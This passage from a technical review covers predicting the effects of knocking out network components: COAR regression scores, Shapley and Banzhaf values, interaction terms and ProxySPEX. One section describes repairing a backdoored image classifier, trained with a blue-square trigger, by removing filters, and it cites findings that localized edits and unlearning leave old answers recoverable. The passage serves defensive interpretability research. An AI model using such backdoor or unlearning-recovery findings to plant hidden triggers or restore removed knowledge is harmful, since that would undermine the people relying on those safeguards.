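The statistic rightly does not single out filter 2, which matters most for the target images but almost as much for the others. But it ranks filter 4 first because that filter's effect is consistent, even though removing it would hardly change anything. It also ranks filter 3 equal to filter 1, although removing filter 3 wouldn't affect the target images. The researcher therefore still has to check the effect of each set of removals and choose how many filters to remove.

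Shah and colleagues removed eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters to stop it from recognizing the class "chain-link fence". Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, with no noticeable effect on other classes. The edit also worked on sketches of the same objects. In another experiment, removing three filters corrected a single error, the network's misclassification of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard.

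They also repaired a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network respond to a trigger. Half of the airplane images in the training data contained a blue square, so the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 of the 2,306 filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 percentage point.

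Shah and colleagues needed only ten pairs of images to choose those 25 filters. Each pair had one image with the square and one without. But they had to know what the trigger looked like, and locating the effect of a known backdoor is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

Removing filters also improved accuracy on groups where a network performs poorly. In a network trained on photographs of birds, removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst group from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell by 5 points.

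The main accounts of these edits include no comparison with edits chosen by single lesions or Shapley values. COAR's scores predict the effects of random knockouts better than single-lesion scores do, but this doesn't prove that COAR's scores select better edits. A fair test would apply the same target-versus-reference comparison to each rule's scores and remove the same number of filters for each rule. Scoring every filter in ResNet-50 by single lesions would take 22,720 runs, while COAR used 100,000 random knockouts.

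### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that removing components is probably not the most effective way to change a model. They used only removal because they wanted to test whether their scores were useful, and they suggest combining the scores with methods that retrain parts of the network.

But retraining a component may work poorly even if knocking it out works well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that where causal tests locate knowledge in language models did not predict where editing succeeds. Bair and colleagues, summarizing this lesson, warn that editing the weights identified by localization isn't always the most effective way to change behavior.

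In the invented network, D is a possible place for an edit, though no knockout would reveal it. C is the obvious target for a knockout, but the useful behavior may depend so heavily on its weights that changing them is risky. Knockout scores measure what happens when a component loses its current function, while an edit depends on what the component could learn to do instead.

Localization can still suggest places to try editing. A researcher who plans to retrain part of a network should make the same small edit in several places, including some with low scores, and compare the results on target and reference examples.

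Those examples need to be varied, because an edit can suppress an answer to one form of a question without removing the knowledge behind it. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that localized edits and unlearning often leave the old answer recoverable, and that making the changes more robust disturbs the model's knowledge of related facts.

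## Predicting the effect of several knockouts at once

Edits like these switch off several components together, and researchers usually choose the components by adding up individual scores. This forecasts the loss from knocking out a set as the sum of its members' scores. Any one set can be tested directly in a single run, so forecasting becomes useful when there are too many candidate sets to try. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.7 seconds per run for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a test of 120 history questions, and uses 96 attention heads at a time. There are about 11 trillion ways to switch off ten of those heads, and testing them all at that speed would take some 600,000 years.

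### Single effects plus interactions

Let L(R) be the true loss from knocking out the set R, so L(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R). For two components,

L({i, j}) = L({i}) + L({j}) + I({i, j}),

where the interaction I({i, j}) is whatever the two single effects leave unexplained. Three components have three pair interactions and one further term for whatever the singles and pairs leave unexplained. For a set of any size,

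L(R) = Σ I(T), summed over every non-empty set T inside R,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|Q|) L(Q), summed over every set Q inside T.

For a single component, I is its single-lesion effect. Vaidyanathan et al. and Gong et al. both derive this decomposition for transformers. It is exact for any network, but it saves no computation, because calculating every term for eleven heads takes 2,048 runs, including the joint knockout that the researcher wanted to predict.

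In the invented network with components A to D, only four terms are nonzero: I({C}) = 6, I({D}) = 1, I({A, B}) = 6 and I({A, B, C}) = −6. The last term is negative because turning off C already removes the signal, so turning off A and B as well has no further effect.

The decomposition shows what each attribution rule leaves out. If some components are already off, knocking out i adds I({i}) plus every interaction between i and those components. A rule that averages this effect over states therefore weights an interaction among t components, in each member's score, by the probability that the other t − 1 are all off.

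| Rule | Weight in each member's score (t ≥ 2) | Total weight with all t members off |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 1 | t |
| Shapley value | 1/t | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(t−1) | t/2^(t−1) |
| Retention rate p | (1 − p)^(t−1) | t(1 − p)^(t−1) |

The correct total is 1 if all t members are off and 0 if any of them still works. Single lesions leave out every interaction, so their forecast is right only when the interactions inside the set cancel or don't exist. Shapley values include every interaction inside the set once, whatever its order, which is the best argument for using them as forecasts. But each Shapley value also includes a share of the component's interactions with components that are still working, and these shares account for the whole error. Banzhaf values have the same problem, and they also give three-way interactions a total weight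 of only ¾, though they weight pair interactions correctly.

Knocking out A and B shows both effects. The Shapley values of A and B add up to include the full 6 points for the interaction between them, and so do their Banzhaf values. The three-way term of −6 shouldn't count, since C still works, but the two Shapley values include two thirds of it and the two Banzhaf values include half. The forecast loss is therefore 6 − 4 = 2 with Shapley values and 6 − 3 = 3 with Banzhaf values, while the true loss is 6.

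*Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* interprets a unit's Shapley value as the expected extra loss from pruning that unit along with a random subset of the others. This is correct for one unit, but adding two units' Shapley values doesn't give the extra loss from pruning that pair, because the random subsets usually include units that the researcher plans to keep.

### Six pair knockouts

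The invented network has six pairs of components. The last column shows the additive scores that best fit the losses for these six pairs: 2 for A, 2 for B, 5 for C and 0 for D.

| Pair off | True loss | Single lesions | Leave-one-in | Shapley | Banzhaf | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| A, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
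| B, C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C, D | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 36 | 144 | 24 | 15.75 | 12 |
| Sum of absolute errors | | 6 | 24 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 |

Banzhaf values have the smallest squared error of the four rules. Single lesions have the smallest absolute error, because they are exactly right for five pairs and completely wrong for the sixth, A and B. The better rule depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone checking whether two simultaneous failures could disable the network would care most about A and B.

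No set of additive scores can bring the squared error below 12. Even the scores that achieve this are misleading about individual components. D gets 0, although removing it always lowers performance by 1, and A gets 2, although removing only A does not lower performance. Scores fitted to knockouts of one size can poorly predict the effects of knockouts of another size.

### Fitting scores to random knockouts

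The last column of the table illustrates the idea behind COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues. Instead of starting from axioms, they choose scores by how well they predict joint knockouts. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Fix the fraction of components to knock out, such as 5%.
2. Draw many random sets of exactly that size. Set the weights of each set to zero, run the network and record its margin for the correct class.
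3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were working. Each component's coefficient is its score.
4. To forecast a new knockout, add the scores of the components that remain to the regression's constant.

Shah and colleagues then drew new random sets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual margins for each image. In ResNet-50, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, a 5% knockout disables 1,136 of the 22,720 filters. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for single lesions, which did best among the four alternatives tested. The squared correlations give a rough estimate of the share of variation explained, about 42% for COAR and 12% for single lesions, so most of the variation remains unexplained even with COAR.

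A single lesion measures one filter's effect while the other 22,719 are working, which is a poor guide to its effect when over a thousand are off. COAR still beat single lesions when it used only a fifth of its random knockouts, which is fewer runs than lesioning each filter once, so its advantage doesn't come from more computation.

Accuracy declines when the test knockouts are larger than the ones used for fitting. Shah and colleagues fitted scores with 10% of the filters off in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.74 for new knockouts of the same size, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. In ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% were better than scores fitted at 10% for small knockouts but worse for large ones.

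The method also works on language models. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and fitted scores with 2.5% of them switched off. On short stories, the correlation for new knockouts was 0.89 with 1% of components off, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. The scores therefore predicted the 1% knockouts best, even though they were fitted at 2.5%. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were lower, at 0.66 for both 1% and 2.5% and 0.58 for 5%.

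### COAR scores and Banzhaf values

COAR's scores differ from weighted Banzhaf values in one respect. COAR keeps the number of working components fixed, while the weighted Banzhaf value lets it vary by switching each component off independently. With enough runs, the difference between the COAR scores of components i and j equals the average of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

over all sets T of the others that bring the total to the fixed number. Weighted Banzhaf values differ by the same average, except that the size of T varies around its expected value.

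For a large network this hardly matters. With 22,720 filters and a retention rate of 0.95, independent knockouts disable 1,136 filters on average, with a standard deviation of only 33. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that dropout likewise almost always leaves roughly the same number of inputs on. The differences between COAR scores at 5% are therefore nearly the same as those between Banzhaf values at p = 0.95, but very different from those between Banzhaf values at p = ½ or between Shapley values.

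Only the differences between scores match, because COAR's data doesn't determine their overall level. Every random set leaves the same number of components working, so adding 1 to every score and subtracting that number from the constant leaves all predictions for sets of that size unchanged. It does change the predictions for other sizes. Including sets of several sizes in the fitting data would help in estimating how much worse a 15% knockout is than a 5% one.

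### What correlations and random sets don't test

A correlation cannot detect this problem, because its value would stay the same if every predicted loss were ten times too small or 3 points too high. Shah and colleagues also calculate the correlation separately for each knockout size, so their results at 10%, 12.5% and 15% don't show whether the method predicts that larger knockouts do more damage. This matters little for ranking sets of the same size, but anyone who needs the actual loss also needs the average error, in the same units as the score.

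Another limitation is that Shah and colleagues tested the forecasts on random sets, while people usually choose which components to remove. Gong and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small show how different random and chosen sets can be. They compared the sum of the single effects with the true joint loss for three sets of heads in the task of naming the other person at the store.

| Heads off | Sum of single effects | Joint loss |
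|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For random sets of eleven heads, the sum of the single-lesion losses was approximately right. A researcher who tested only random sets would conclude that single lesions forecast joint knockouts well, then underestimate the damage from this particular set by almost half. The error comes from the interaction between the name movers and their backups. Removing only the name movers causes a loss of 0.28, and removing only the backups causes a loss of 0.30. These add up to 0.58, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72, more than half the joint loss. Random sets rarely include both a component and its backups, but a researcher who removes all the heads with a given function includes both on purpose.

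Removing a chosen set of heads can also do less harm than removing a random set. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports an example in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Removing random heads caused a significant loss, but removing up to 50 heads whose attention seemed to track gene regulation did not.

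### When removing more heads does less harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that adding separate effects gave a larger error on the same GPT-2 task. Knocking out the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and knocking out the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These add up to 6.19, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered the margin by only 3.68, less than knocking out the circuit alone. The same was true of 860 of the 1,000 individual sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain the result.

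The interaction between the two groups is about −2.5, and it reverses the effect of the second group. While the circuit works, the other 118 heads help the network choose the right name. When the circuit is off, they push the network toward the wrong name, and removing them raises the margin by 1.08. No fixed score for these heads can therefore give the correct sign of their effect in both cases.

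Adding single effects can also fail for two heads. L10H7 pushes against the right name, so knocking it out alone raises the margin by 1.25. With the S-Inhibition head L8H6 already off, knocking out L10H7 raises the margin by only 0.62. Adding the two single effects underestimates the loss from knocking out both heads by about 0.63.

The sign of an interaction can follow a pattern when researchers know what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one head that helps detect the repeated name. In every pair, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the single losses, by up to 0.50. This makes sense if the detectors supply the S-Inhibition heads with information, because removing both then does little more harm than removing one. Without such knowledge, the sign is hard to predict. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026)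 compared joint and summed effects for three pairs of one attention head and one MLP layer, and found no rule that predicted the sign.

### Models with interaction terms

The obvious remedy is to include interactions in the forecasting formula, but there are usually too many to measure separately. The 96 heads that Butler and colleagues studied form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, and ResNet-50's filters form 258 million pairs. The formula therefore needs some structure that reduces the number of measurements.

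*SPEX* (2025) describes a method that assumes only a few interactions matter and finds them with techniques from error-correcting codes. It can handle more than 1,000 input features, but it can fail if many interactions matter. According to Butler and colleagues, it also needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Their method, ProxySPEX, achieves the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. It also relies on a pattern they found in language models, where a large interaction among several features usually comes with large effects for smaller groups of the same features.

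ProxySPEX runs the language model on random sets of components, where each component is on with probability ½. It fits the outputs with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them. It then converts the trees into a formula with interaction terms and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in two tests on input features. Researchers can search the formula for the best set of a given size without running the language model again.

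Butler and colleagues tried this on attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using three adjacent layers at a time from the beginning, middle or end of the model. They ran 5,000 random knockouts for each group, which took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100. They then used the formula to select the best set of heads to keep at each of several sizes, and tested these sets on 111 new history questions. The sets from ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those from a linear regression on the same knockouts, and higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size.

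This test is closer to practical use than one on random sets, because the method has to predict well for sets it selects itself. But it measures only how good the selected sets are and doesn't compare their predicted and actual losses. Butler and colleagues also amplified the remaining heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones, doubling their outputs when half were off. The interactions they found may therefore differ from those in a network where heads are zeroed without amplifying the rest.

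A model with interaction terms still needs data that match the planned knockout. Ding and colleagues' small network for predicting the effect of missing layers can represent interactions, but it predicted poorly when the number of missing layers differed from those in its training data.

Shah and colleagues suggested replacing COAR's linear formula with decision trees or other nonlinear models. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, applied this idea to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. They fitted a nonlinear model to the network's responses to 50,000 small disturbances of each jet and used it to estimate interactions between pairs and triples of particles. For one type of network with eight blocks, the model typically explained 99% of the variance in the responses to new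 disturbances. For a plainer transformer of the same depth, it explained about 85% or slightly more, depending on the type of jet.

Despite the title, Laatu and colleagues disturb the particles in the input rather than the network's components. The interactions they report also describe small changes around the undisturbed jet, while a knockout is a large change. Their model's accuracy is encouraging for nonlinear forecasts in general, but it doesn't show that such a model could predict joint knockouts.

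### Redundancy and synergy in one number

Interaction scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number per pair cannot represent both redundancy, where one component can replace another, and synergy, where components need each other. Researchers often read the scores as evidence of one or the other.

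They prove this for a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any input with a random value makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected error is ½ unless all three inputs are intact, when it is 0. Some interaction scores assign the effect to the whole trio and give every pair 0. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the effect over the pairs and give each a score of magnitude ¼. A reader can't tell from either number that all three inputs are necessary.

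The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a universal impossibility result. A pair score of 0 is correct for the pair, and a researcher can find the missing effect by calculating the three-way term. The example contains only synergy, so it doesn't show redundancy and synergy canceling each other out.

A better example is a network with three components that works whenever at least two of them do. When the third component is on, the network works with either member of the other pair. Removing one member leaves the loss unchanged and removing both raises it by 1, so the interaction in the loss is +1. When the third component is off, the network works only if both members of the pair are on. Removing either one raises the loss by 1, and removing both also raises it by 1, so the interaction is −1. The average over the two states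 is 0, the same score as for two components that never interact.

Aghilar and colleagues propose recording the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy that a pair shows in any state. Both scores are 1 for every pair in the three-component network. Their method also profiles each component by its smallest gain, its gain alone and its largest gain, which are 0, 0 and 6 for A in the network with A to D. The method defines a component's redundancy as its gain alone minus its smallest gain, so A's profile shows none, although B can fully replace A. The pair scores do reveal this redundancy, so they are safer to use here.

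Calculating the strongest effects exactly requires measuring every state. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads of GPT-2 small, which have 1,024 states, and report that the method separates redundant backup heads from pairs that depend on each other. For all 144 heads, they would have to sample states, and sampling could miss the strongest interactions.

Separating redundancy from synergy helps to explain a network, but predicting the effect of several knockouts requires the interaction in one particular state. If two of the three components fail in the intact network, that interaction is +1. The exact decomposition gives this value because it measures every interaction starting from the intact network. The average, which is 0, and the pair of maximum values do not provide it.

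### Shapley or Banzhaf values for forecasts

No published study appears to have directly compared how well Shapley and Banzhaf values predict the effect of knocking out several network components at once. Shah and colleagues' comparison includes neither Shapley values nor Banzhaf values at p = ½. The nearest evidence concerns inputs rather than components. Butler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, predicted a model's output on partly masked inputs less accurately than a constant would, while a fitted linear regression did much better.

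That comparison favors the regression because it scores both methods by squared error over random masks, which is exactly what the regression minimizes. The SHAP scores may also have done worse because of both sampling error and Shapley's choice of weights.

The invented network allows a comparison without sampling error. The table gives the sum of squared errors for all knockouts of each size.

| Components off | Single lesions | Shapley | Banzhaf |
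|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 15.75 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

Shapley values do better than Banzhaf values when few or almost all components are knocked out, and worse in between, as their weights would suggest. A real network could behave differently. A fair test would estimate both kinds of score, along with scores fitted at the planned knockout rate, from the same number of runs. It would compare their errors on random knockout sets and on sets chosen as a user would choose them.
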